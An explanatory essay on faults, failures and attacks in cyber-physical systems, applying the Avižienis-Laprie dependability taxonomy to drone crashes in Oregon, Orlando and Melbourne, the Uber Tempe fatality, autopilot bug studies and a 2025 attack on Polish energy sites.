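# Faults and attacks in cyber-physical systems: how dependability and security differ, and where they must be combined

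## Faults, errors and failures in machines that act on the world

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical processes in a closed loop. Examples include driverless cars, drones, power grids, chemical plants and many medical devices. Cardenas (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security Knowledge Area*, traces the term to 2006, when Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined it to bring research on water, transport, energy and other industries under one heading. Automatic control is far older. The steam governor, which regulates an engine without a computer, appeared in 1788.

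A machine can go wrong because somebody designed, specified, configured or used it badly, or because somebody disrupted it on purpose. Engineers concerned with mistakes and breakdowns use the term dependability for a system's ability to keep its service failures within acceptable limits of frequency and severity. Security, the term used by engineers concerned with adversaries, means preserving a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorized action. The two groups used separate vocabularies for decades. In 2004, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, offered them a single set of definitions.

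### The closed loop

A delivery drone's sensors measure its position, rotation and height. One of them may be a lidar, which measures height by bouncing laser light off the ground. An estimator combines the readings into a best guess of where the drone is and how it is moving. A controller compares that guess with the planned route and works out what each motor should do. The motors move the drone, and the sensors measure its new position. An operator at a ground station uploads the mission and can change it in flight. The estimator and controller run on the flight controller, the onboard software and hardware that keep the drone stable and on course.

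Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, writes the loop as three equations for each time step $k$:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$$

Here $x$ is the true physical state, $u$ the command to the motors, $w$ a disturbance such as a gust, $y$ the sensor reading and $v$ the noise in it. The controller $\pi$ works from the estimate $\hat{x}$ and the route $r$, not from the true state $x$. If the height estimate is five metres too high, the controller cuts thrust and the drone sinks five metres below its route, even though every part of the control software works as its programmers intended.

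A wrong number in an accounting program can sit in a table until someone corrects it, but one in the control loop affects thrust within a cycle. The resulting action changes the surroundings and the observations available to later cycles, as *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out for physical AI systems in general. Bulusu shows how a small error can spread with the example of a single acoustic tone that makes a drone's gyroscope resonate. The gyroscope reports a slightly wrong rate of turn, the estimator uses that value, the attitude controller responds to a rotation that is not happening, and the drone loses stability.

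Ordinary computing has a remedy for a wrong state. The system saves a checkpoint now and then, and after an error it rolls back to the last good one. Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems*, show how much of this survives contact with a moving machine. Their method stores a trusted estimate and all the motor commands since. When a sensor goes bad, it replays those commands through a model of the machine's motion. In the simplest, linear case, matrices $A$ and $B$ describe that motion. The method takes the checkpoint made $N$ steps ago as its first estimate, $\hat{x}_{k-N}$, and applies one rule $N$ times until it reaches the present step $k$:

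$$\hat{x}_{j+1} = A\,\hat{x}_j + B\,u_j, \qquad j = k-N, \dots, k-1$$

This rolls the estimate forward to the present. It gives the controller a sound estimate of where the drone is now, but it doesn't put the drone back where it was, and it cannot help if the drone has meanwhile hit a wall. The estimate also gets worse the longer the sensor stays bad, so Sridhar and colleagues limit how long a system may rely on it.

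### From fault to failure

The 2004 definitions start from service, which is a system's behaviour as its users (people or other machines) perceive it. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

The word "adjudged" matters because one can always ask for a further cause, such as why the programmer slipped. In their earlier report *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell describe the fault as the concept that stops this regress, and they accept that a repair shop and a semiconductor physicist will stop at different places. Identifying a failure also takes judgement, because the test is what the system was for. A drone that follows its written specification exactly can still fail if the specification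 was wrong.

A fault is dormant until an input or condition makes it produce an error, and then it is active. The error may cause further errors inside the same component. Once an error reaches the boundary where another component receives service, the first component has failed, and its failure is a fault for the second. This chain can continue from a chip up to a company.

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones went from fault to error to failure on 16 December 2024 at a test range in Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that the first drone dropped its package, flew back to the pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), its software cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone's software did the same at 183 feet.

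A recent software update introduced the fault. The first drone had flown out and back without trouble, so until then the fault was either dormant or producing errors that did no damage. The error was an incorrect altitude indication during the landing sequence. It propagated when the software used the wrong altitude to derive a second wrong state, "landed", and then commanded the motors to stop. That command turned the error into a service failure, and the drone fell. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from the update, according to the accident record reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

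What activated the fault is less clear. Claims Journal reports that the drones were flying through light rain and, citing the NTSB, that the update had made the lidar more susceptible to rain. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Two crashes in four minutes still suggest some shared condition. Such uncertainty is common with software, because many faults that survive testing are activated only by rare combinations of inputs and internal states that investigators struggle to reproduce.

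An error does not always cause a failure. Later computation may overwrite the wrong value or never use it, or redundancy in the system may contain it. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches on its underside that closed when the drone touched the ground. An unnamed person cited by Claims Journal said the MK27's software confirmed a landing if two of the three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a bad lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors. Amazon left the switches off the MK30 but says it found ways to replicate the missing sensors, and it calls it irresponsible to assume that the old arrangement would have prevented the crashes.

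Many failures are less dramatic than this. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mission (Im)Possible*, found 105 previously unknown logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilot programs. One of them involves waypoint altitudes, which PX4 stores relative to the drone's home point. Suppose home is 100 metres above sea level and the next waypoint is 50 metres above home, so the drone steers for 150 metres. In mid-flight the operator changes the home altitude to 120 metres. The steering target stays at 150, because PX4 recomputes it only when somebody changes the mission or the drone reaches a waypoint. But PX4 continually checks whether the drone has reached the waypoint, and that check uses the new home altitude, which puts the waypoint at 170 metres. When the drone arrives at 150, the check finds it 20 metres off, so the waypoint never counts as reached and the drone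 circles indefinitely. No component has broken, and the fault stays dormant unless somebody changes the home altitude in flight.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that "fault", "error" and "failure" mean different things in different standards. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 vocabulary, an error can be a human action and a fault is how that error shows up in software, so the error comes first. Bulusu keeps the 2004 order, with the fault first, but narrows the terms to control. A fault is a deviation in a signal, an error is a deviation in the estimated state, and a failure is the breach of a condition that safety or the mission requires.

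### What the two traditions want from a system

Dependability and security are both bundles of attributes, and the bundles overlap.

| Attribute | Meaning | For the delivery drone | Who stresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | readiness for correct service | it can take off when an order arrives | both |
| Reliability | continuity of correct service | it keeps flying correctly until the job is over | dependability |
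| Safety | absence of catastrophic consequences for people and the environment | it does not fall on anyone | dependability |
| Integrity | absence of improper alterations | its code, settings and mission are what they should be | both |
| Maintainability | ability to undergo repairs and modifications | engineers can swap a sensor or correct the software | dependability |
| Confidentiality | absence of unauthorized disclosure | strangers cannot read customers' addresses | security |

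Avižienis and colleagues add that the split describes where most of the work goes, and that security engineers do care about maintenance.

High availability does not guarantee reliability, though the two are easy to confuse. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* equates an availability of 99.9 per cent with 8 hours and 46 minutes of outage a year, which a parcel service might well accept if the outages fell at night. A flight controller that stopped for one second in every thousand would have the same availability, but no drone could fly with it. Integrity also means different things in dependability and in security, where an "improper" alteration is an unauthorized one. Amazon's update was presumably authorized, so it broke no security rule, but it left the drone with a false altitude.

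Engineers have four means of obtaining these attributes. Fault prevention keeps faults out, for instance with design rules and programming languages that rule out certain mistakes. Fault removal finds and corrects existing faults through inspection, proof, testing and later maintenance. Liang and colleagues' search, which runs suspect commands in a simulator, is an example of fault removal. Fault tolerance keeps service correct while faults are active, usually by detecting the error and recovering from it. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will take effect and with what consequences. No single means is enough, because prevention misses some faults and corrections can introduce new ones. A system therefore needs tolerance as well, and the tolerance mechanisms need testing because their designs can also contain faults.

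Fault prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting all have counterparts in defending against an adversary. A firewall is fault prevention, a penetration test is fault removal, and intrusion detection is the error-detection half of fault tolerance. Forecasting carries over least well. According to the 2004 paper, evaluating security against intentional faults was widely thought unfeasible or uninformative because it had no accepted basis in probability.

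### Vulnerabilities and attacks

A fault can lie inside the system or come from outside it. An external fault can usually do harm only if an internal fault, called a vulnerability, allows it to. An attack is classed as a malicious external fault.

PX4's home-altitude flaw fits both definitions. If the operator types a wrong home altitude by mistake, the input is a non-malicious external fault, and the flaw in the code lets it strand the drone. If an intruder sends the same command in order to strand the drone, the input is an attack. The vulnerability and every later step, up to the circling drone, are the same in both cases. Avižienis and colleagues draw a parallel with hardware, where stray radiation "exploits" a lack of shielding much as an intruder exploits a software flaw. The definition of an attack leaves out malicious faults that are inside the system from the start, such as a logic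 bomb that a developer plants in the drone's code.

### Safe states

When a system can no longer operate normally, its designers want it to enter a safe state, a condition that harms nobody. For example, a driverless car stops or a drone lands. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell use the term more widely, to cover correct service and all incorrect service that isn't catastrophic. By "safe" they mean free from catastrophic damage, "not from danger".

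Drones have several safe states of increasing severity. According to *Glitch in the Sky* (2026), PX4 by default first holds position to give a pilot time to take over. If nobody does, it takes an action such as returning to the launch point, landing, disarming (switching the motors off) or terminating the flight. Amazon's MK30 can make what the company calls a safe contingent landing, in which the drone changes from forward to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot. According to FLYING, a drone made one in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 after clipping an internet cable and damaging its propellers, and nobody was hurt.

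Whether a state is safe depends on where the machine is. Stopping the motors is right for a drone on its pad, but the two drones in Oregon did so about 200 feet above the ground. Designers therefore require certain conditions to be met before a machine takes a drastic action. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) lists the conditions for ArduPilot's crash check, which include a lean of at least 15 degrees, very little acceleration and a thrust direction more than 30 degrees from the one intended, all lasting at least two seconds. These checks can also fail. *Glitch in the Sky* considers an attacker who disturbs the processor as it makes the decision, so that the flight controller ignores a critical sensor failure and never enters the safe state.

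### Two communities and one scheme

Dependability researchers began to settle their terms in 1980, when two professional bodies in fault-tolerant computing set up a joint committee on concepts and terminology. Seven position papers followed in 1982, and a synthesis by Laprie in 1985. Computer security researchers had developed their own vocabulary, mostly without reference to dependability, and were concerned mainly with confidentiality.

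A few people worked on both dependability and security. In 1986 Dobson and Randell wrote about building reliable, secure systems out of unreliable, insecure components, and Fray, Deswarte and Powell proposed scattering fragments of information to defend against intruders, a technique that also tolerates physical faults. A conference series that began in 1989 brought researchers from the two fields into regular contact. A 1992 book added malicious faults to the dependability taxonomy and treated security as another attribute of dependability. Later versions of the taxonomy split security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Landwehr, who had published a taxonomy of security flaws in 1994, joined the three dependability researchers for the 2004 paper.

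They gave two reasons for a single scheme. First, dependability researchers had realized that faults without malice were only part of the problem, and security researchers had realized that integrity and availability needed more attention. Second, users need a balance of properties that often conflict, and that balance is hard to strike when each property has its own theory. The chain from fault to error to failure is a further argument for a single scheme, because a wrong altitude value in a flight controller stops the motors whether it came from a careless update or an intruder.

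Dependability and security share terms, but their defences are not interchangeable. Cardenas recalls that before the security of cyber-physical systems became a mainstream field, there was much confusion over whether safety systems and fault tolerance would also stop attackers. These protections generally assume independent, non-malicious failures, and an adversary who knows this can circumvent them.

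Research on dependability and security also remained separate. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 458 papers on drones and excluded studies mainly about cybersecurity, because it limited its scope to reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. That scope is reasonable for a survey, but it keeps the two fields apart. The dependability papers also covered these four attributes unevenly. Reliability came up 380 times and availability 195, while safety and maintainability were among the terms that appeared least.

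## Faults without malice: design, specification, configuration and operation

Amazon's faulty update and PX4's home-altitude flaw were both software mistakes and, as far as anyone knows, nobody meant any harm by them. Faults without malice also include worn-out parts, wrong assumptions about the world, outdated settings and risks that people chose to take.

### Eight questions about a fault

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, with two classes under each. The last column of the table classifies the PX4 flaw from each viewpoint.

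| Viewpoint | The two classes | PX4's home-altitude flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | arises in development, or during use | development |
| Boundary | inside the system, or outside it | inside |
| Cause | natural, or human-made | human-made |
| Dimension | hardware, or software | software |
| Objective | malicious, or non-malicious | non-malicious |
| Intent | deliberate, or non-deliberate | non-deliberate |
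| Capability | accident, or incompetence | presumably accident |
| Persistence | permanent, or transient | permanent |

Eight questions with two answers each give $2^8 = 256$ combinations, but most make no sense. Natural faults involve no human objective, intent or competence, so three of the questions don't apply to them. They also always affect hardware, so a fourth question has only one possible answer. Five combinations of natural faults remain: production defects, permanent or transient internal wear during use, and permanent or transient outside interference during use. Malicious faults account for six more, because the taxonomy doesn't sort them by intent or competence. The other 20 are human-made faults without malice, ten of them mistakes and ten bad decisions. That makes 31 likely combinations, and Avižienis and colleagues allow that there may be others.

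The figure is the number of kinds of fault and does not measure how often each kind occurs. The list is mainly useful to people writing a system's dependability and security requirements. They have to decide which classes of fault the system must withstand, and if they overlook one, that omission is itself a fault in the specification.

### Telling the classes apart

A system has a design fault when its specification is correct but the developers built something that does not match it. Avižienis and colleagues class design faults as development faults, along with those that come from faulty tools or bought-in components. They count maintenance as part of development, so a bad software update to a drone already in service is also a development fault.

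With a specification fault, the developers built what the specification described, but the specification was wrong or incomplete. It may rest on an unwarranted assumption, contradict itself or contain a typing mistake. It may also set a requirement that is too strict. The first specification for the AAS, a planned replacement for ageing US air traffic control systems, allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 raised the limit to five minutes.

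A configuration fault is a wrong setting in a system that may otherwise be sound. If somebody introduces the wrong setting while changing a running system, the 2004 paper calls it a reconfiguration fault. Configuration faults are not always clearly separate from design faults. An autopilot that accepts dangerous values for a parameter has a design fault, whichever value the operator picks.

"Operational" is the loosest of these terms. In the 2004 taxonomy, it covers every fault that arises during use, including configuration faults and faults caused by cosmic rays. In a narrower sense, an operational fault is something a person does wrong, or fails to do, while running a system whose code and settings are correct. An example is a pilot launching a working drone into a gale.

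### Bad decisions

In ten of the 31 combinations, a person acts deliberately but means no harm and does not realize that the action creates a fault. This class is easy to miss because "deliberate" suggests sabotage.

Developers can introduce faults without malice when they trade safety or security for acceptable performance, ease of use or lower cost. Operators can do so when they improvise in an unforeseen situation or break a procedure without realizing the possible consequences. According to Avižienis and colleagues, people often recognize these faults only after a failure. Some of these faults are also vulnerabilities, since a developer who leaves out a protection to save money makes a future attack easier.

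Mistakes and bad decisions need different remedies. If a pilot accidentally types 5 where the procedure calls for 1, a second person reading the screen will probably notice. If the pilot has decided that 5 is good enough, they will answer yes when asked "are you sure?", so somebody has to question the reasoning, preferably somebody with the authority to refuse.

The most contentious distinction among human-made faults is between accident and incompetence. By the usual convention, anything done without malice is an accident. Avižienis and colleagues object that people who lack the competence for a job make some very harmful mistakes and very bad decisions, and that a complete taxonomy shouldn't conceal this. They extend the point to whole organizations, citing the Advanced Automation System (AAS), which wasted $1.5 billion and never went into service.

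The reason to distinguish incompetence from an expert's slip is that incompetence calls for training, licensing or a different contractor, none of which would help against the slip. But the fault itself looks the same either way. An expert and a novice can type the same wrong number, and only knowledge of the person tells them apart. Avižienis and colleagues accept that deciding the matter will probably take a board of inquiry or a court. However, some boards of inquiry, such as the NTSB, do not assign fault or blame, and the law bars the NTSB's reports from civil suits for damages. An engineer who relies on those reports can therefore answer most of the eight questions about an accident, but usually not the one about competence.

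### Orlando, 2024

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements flew a holiday show with 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones failed to accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, had the whole fleet connected about five minutes before showtime, and then rebooted every drone. All showed green except two, which the crew removed.

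At a drone show at Lake Eola in Orlando, the drones lifted off in uneven layers. As they moved into their first picture, they shifted position and altitude. Some collided, and many fell. One struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

The preliminary report lists several things that were wrong before takeoff. Nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths. The centre of the show was out of line with the launch site, and the show was 7 degrees off its intended heading. The geofence, a virtual boundary around the flying area, was set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

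The NTSB issued its final conclusions in September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the agency found that the show's centre was about 5 metres from its intended position, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths and several crossed during takeoff. The misalignment also brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators, which is how far a seven-degree rotation moves a point 150 metres from the pivot. The centre error therefore explains why the drones collided, while the heading and the fence help to explain why people were so close to the collisions.

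When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The crew also took two drones out of the show, but WDBO does not link them to the two that missed the change. WDBO also does not mention the unsent file, so it is hard to say how much the file mattered compared with the wrong centre.

The fence setting was correct until Sky Elements changed its rule, which made it a fault. The company had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre 12 days before the show, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value. In the 2004 terms, not updating the setting was an omission, a failure to act when action was due.

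Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check critical settings before launch, and this gap underlay all of these problems. The green indicators may also have given false reassurance, because they evidently did not depend on whether a drone had its final flight path.

The pilot also deliberately let the show continue once the drones began to fall, because he thought pausing it and recovering hundreds of drones in mid-air would be more dangerous. The remaining drones landed safely. If more of them had fallen on the crowd, investigators might well have classed the same decision as a fault.

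### Melbourne, 2023

In Melbourne, the weather was the main problem and the settings mattered less. On 14 July 2023, a pilot launched 500 Damoda Newton drones over Victoria Harbour for a show tied to a sporting event, and 427 ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025), gives the manufacturer's wind limit as 15.6 knots (29 kilometres an hour).

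The crew had good reason to think about wind, because the evening before it had been so far above the limit that they cut a planned test down to ten drones hovering at 10 metres. The test was mainly meant to detect radio interference, and it recorded very little. Such interference can also be deliberate, as when a show in Hong Kong was jammed. On the day of the show, the pilot took wind readings with a handheld meter, and the highest was 14 knots. When the copilot said that conditions were suitable, the pilot replied that all the readings were from ground level and that nobody had tested for gusts at the height where the drones would fly. They took no further readings, and the pilot told the client that they were good to launch.

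Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, the ground station had recorded errors on 45 drones, a sign that they were out of position. It recorded errors on another 78 in the next half-minute. The swarm continued automatically to the show area, where the wind was more than twice the limit. Drones in a show may fly only 1.5 metres apart and have no sensors for avoiding one another, so each relies on all the others being in the right place at the right time. The drones collided and crossed the fence. The pilot sent a command to hold position, but had not selected any drones to receive it. A second attempt five seconds later worked, but too late to save most of the swarm. Soon afterwards, the ground station lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds.

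The ground station computer displayed the wind speed the drones were encountering. The pilot did not know about this feature, and the software did not raise an alert when the wind exceeded the limit. The ATSB found that the operating company had no procedure for checking that its pilots knew the software's relevant functions. It also found that the pilot had an unusually heavy workload and was probably under pressure to go ahead. In the last hour, the client wanted to know whether the show would happen, other people kept interrupting, and the pilot had to use an unfamiliar software function to move the show away from a boat's mast.

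The missing alert is a design fault if the software's requirements included one, and a specification fault if they did not. The manufacturer told the investigators that an alert was technically possible and that it was considering one for a future release. This suggests that the requirements did not include one, and that the fault was therefore in the specification.

Moving the show also led to a bad decision of the kind described above. To clear the mast, the pilot raised the whole show above the 120-metre limit in the company's approval. The pilot went ahead after a colleague pointed out that the surrounding buildings gave some shielding. The ATSB concluded that the crew's breaches of their operating limits did not contribute to the accident, so an inquiry that stopped at the deliberate rule-breaking would have missed the cause.

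### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles an hour, that put her about 110 metres away. The system tracked her from then on, and nothing in it had broken, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive, reporting on the investigation, adds that the system did not predict that she would cross because she was not at a crosswalk. It also repeatedly changed its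 classification of her and recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks was false for a public road. If Uber's requirements left out people who cross elsewhere, this was a specification fault of the "unwarranted assumption" kind. If the requirements included them but the software did not, it was a design fault.

Several decisions then removed safeguards that might have compensated for this fault. Uber designed the system not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid, and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut back to a single operator per car less than five months before the crash. The unit running the tests had no separate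 safety division or formal safety plan.

The operator was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. She had looked away deliberately but without malice. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It found that Uber had not adequately recognized this risk.

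### Where the analyst stops

The table sorts the main findings from the three accidents into the 2004 classes. Neither the NTSB nor the ATSB uses this taxonomy, and some entries are debatable.

| Accident | Fault | Class | Mistake or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando | centre and heading of the show wrong | configuration | mistake |
| Orlando | flight-path file not sent | operation | mistake |
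| Orlando | fence left at the old value | configuration | mistake |
| Orlando | no independent check of settings | design of the company's procedures | unclear |
| Melbourne | launch without a wind reading at show height | operation | decision |
| Melbourne | no alert for excessive wind | specification or design | unclear |
| Melbourne | no check that pilots knew the software | design of the company's procedures | unclear |
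| Tempe | no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks | specification or design | unclear |
| Tempe | emergency braking ruled out, Volvo's systems off | design | decision |
| Tempe | operator looked at her phone | operation | decision |

The Orlando, Tempe and Melbourne accidents each involved faults in more than one class, so what counts as "the cause" depends on how far back investigators trace them. The NTSB named an error by the person operating the system as the probable cause in both Orlando and Tempe. In Orlando the pilot failed to position the show's centre over the launch site, and in Tempe the operator failed to watch the road. For Tempe, it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, the pedestrian's choice of crossing point and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. The ATSB's summary of its Melbourne report set out a chain of findings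 without singling out one as the probable cause.

Asking which fault, if removed, would have prevented an accident does not always identify a single cause. In Tempe, either an attentive operator or better software might have saved the woman's life. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. According to Fortune, Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have identified her and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

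The companies' repairs suggest that a more practical way to choose is to look for what can be changed most reliably. Sky Elements allowed more setup time and required a chief pilot or second-in-command to verify the preparations. The Melbourne operator now has two approved pilots at every show and sends up single drones to measure the wind. Uber made the Volvo's warning and braking systems available again while its own system was driving. All three companies added a further safeguard to back up the person at the controls, who will eventually make another mistake.

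### What bug reports add

Investigated accidents are rare and severe, so they are a poor guide to how common each class of fault is. Bug reports cover more ordinary problems. Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Avis*, reviewed 394 reports, 206 for ArduPilot and 188 for PX4, that the projects' developers had resolved between 2016 and 2019. They discarded 29 about development tools and 150 that were duplicates, false alarms, irrelevant or too vague to understand, then sorted the remaining 215 bugs by root cause.

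Semantic bugs, in which the drone's logic is wrong although no hardware has failed, made up 68 per cent of the bugs. Sensor bugs, in which the software mishandles a sensor failure, made up 20 per cent. The remaining 12 per cent or so were memory errors and a mixed group that included timing problems between parallel tasks. Memory errors may have been rare because both projects already used a tool that detects them before release.

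The proportions change with severity. About 90 per cent of the semantic bugs had no noticeable effect on the drone, and many only produced an odd log message. Sensor bugs accounted for 40 per cent of the bugs that caused crashes. In one of them, ArduPilot loses its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, at the end of a landing. The software detects the failure and switches to flying home by GPS. That is sensible at high altitude, but GPS measures height too coarsely for a drone less than two metres above the ground, and the drone can crash. The programmers had planned for the sensor failure but had not considered where the drone might be when it happened.

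These figures describe code from several years ago, and newer work does not update them directly. According to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, Wang and colleagues examined 569 bugs in the same two autopilot families and identified eight kinds specific to drones, including wrong parameter limits, misused formulas and faulty initialization. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) covers robots more generally. Among 1,402 closed bug reports in projects built on ROS, a common software framework for robots, it found 364 bugs, about a quarter, in the interactions it studied.

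No user had reported the 105 flaws that Liang and colleagues found in 2026. Their software agents, built on language models, proposed 428 possible flaws. After successive rounds of filtering and simulated flights, manual checks confirmed 107 reports, a few of which described the same flaw. In one flaw, a drone told to pause keeps flying to its next waypoint. In another, certain commands skip the geofence check, so the drone can fly into a restricted area. The total depends on what the search could find, unlike a count of bug reports, which depends on what users noticed and developers repaired.

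Neither kind of count would have included the wrong settings in Orlando. An operator who types a bad value has no reason to report a bug in the autopilot, so studies of code repositories will miss most configuration and operational faults.

### When the software's model no longer fits the machine

Some failures are hard to classify because every component seems to work. Bulusu proposes the term control-semantic fault for cases in which the physical system and the software's interpretation of it diverge. The standard example is a drone that takes on a heavier load. The load changes how the drone responds to its motors, so the controller needs new gains, the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts to a deviation. If nobody updates them, the drone may become unstable even though its sensors, motors and code all work.

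A simplified case with one variable shows how this happens. Let $x_k$ be the drone's deviation from its intended attitude at step $k$, let $a$ describe how the deviation develops without correction, and let the controller apply a correction of $K$ times the deviation. Then

$$x_{k+1} = (a - K)\,x_k$$

Suppose the engineers measured $a = 1.2$ and chose $K = 0.5$. Each step multiplies the deviation by 0.7, so after ten steps less than 3 per cent of it remains. If a new load then raises $a$ to 1.6 and $K$ stays the same, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1, and after ten steps it is about 2.6 times its original size and still growing. For a real drone, $a$ and $K$ become matrices. Bulusu writes the changed dynamics as $A'$, and the drone is stable only if all the eigenvalues of $A' - BK$ have a magnitude below 1. Monitors that check individual values may not detect the instability until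 it is critical, because each reading and command still looks plausible on its own.

Bulusu's other examples include calibration drift, which can make software that combines several sensors misinterpret their readings even though each sensor works, and a change in how often the controller samples its sensors, which can make a stable system unstable. Laboratory tests tend to miss such faults because they seldom reproduce the combinations of drift, delay and load that occur in the field.

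Bulusu says that these mismatches often account for a large portion of real-world failures, but gives no count. The category also overlaps with older ones. The overloaded drone has a configuration fault in its gains, a specification fault if the designers assumed that the load would never change, and an operational fault if the manual forbade the extra weight. Taken literally, the definition would even cover Orlando, where the software placed the centre of the show 5 metres from its correct position and the drones collided while following their instructions.

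The term "control-semantic" is still useful because it draws attention to the fit between software and machine, which an engineer who tests each component separately will not see. It works less well as one of Bulusu's three origins for a disturbance, alongside "unintentional" and "adversarial", because it describes what went wrong rather than whether anyone intended it. The same paper describes attacks in which an adversary alters a drone's load to create a mismatch between software and machine, so a control-semantic fault can be an accident or an attack.

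## Deliberate disruption and the adversary

A drone can become unstable because a depot worker overloaded it by mistake or because somebody wanted it to crash. The worker's mistake affects whichever drone is being loaded, whatever the weather, while a saboteur can choose the drone, wait for a windy afternoon and repeat the attack the next day if it works.

Adversaries can look for the worst input and the worst moment. They can cause several events that would rarely coincide by chance, repeat whatever works, and change their methods when a defence blocks them. For example, Taylor and colleagues described an ArduPilot bug in which losing the inertial sensors in the last two metres of a landing can cause a crash. If those two metres take four seconds of a 20-minute flight, a sensor failure at a random time has a 1 in 300 chance of happening then, whereas an attacker able to disturb the sensors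 could wait for the landing.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts the everyday job of programming "Murphy's computer", named after the law that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, with the harder job of programming "Satan's computer". Engineers usually assume that the computer is more or less good and the program is probably fairly bad. Satan's computer is a network that an opponent controls, and its answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong" just when that does the most damage.

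Their subject was cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages that computers use to establish who they are communicating with. These protocols are hard to get right, even though one may have only two to five messages. One well-known protocol contained a serious flaw for 12 years before anyone noticed, and another, which Needham had helped to design in 1978, contained one for 17 years.

In Needham's protocol, Bob checks that he is talking to Alice by sending her an encrypted number that only she can decrypt, and she returns the decrypted number. If Alice starts a session with Charlie, who is dishonest, he can start a session with Bob in her name and forward Bob's encrypted number to her. She thinks the number is from Charlie, decrypts it and sends it back to him. He passes it to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to playing postal chess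 against two grandmasters by relaying each one's moves to the other. Putting the sender's name in the message prevents the attack.

Testing the protocol against random noise, even for years, would not have exposed this flaw. Noise garbles messages, but Charlie's attack requires several valid messages to reach the wrong people in a particular order.

Satan's computer is a worst case, and most real opponents are less capable. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. The designers of one prepayment electricity meter protected the amount of money on each token but not the tariff, so people could make tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour. Such a token kept a meter running almost indefinitely.

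Anderson and Needham also hoped that designing for Satan's computer would help with Murphy's. Their main rule is to make explicit who a message concerns, what it means and how fresh it is. This rule would have helped PX4's programmers even without an adversary. In the home-altitude flaw, the drone steers for a height calculated from an old home altitude, and nothing marks that height as out of date.

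### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, describes the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson. The team later found that the intruders had also reached a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people.

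The attacks came during frost and snowstorms just before New Year. A loss of heating would have done the most harm then, though CERT Polska does not say that the intruders chose the date for its weather. The intruders cut 30 farms off from their grid operators on the same morning by repeating similar steps at each site, partly by automation. Independent breakdowns would almost never cut off that many farms at once.

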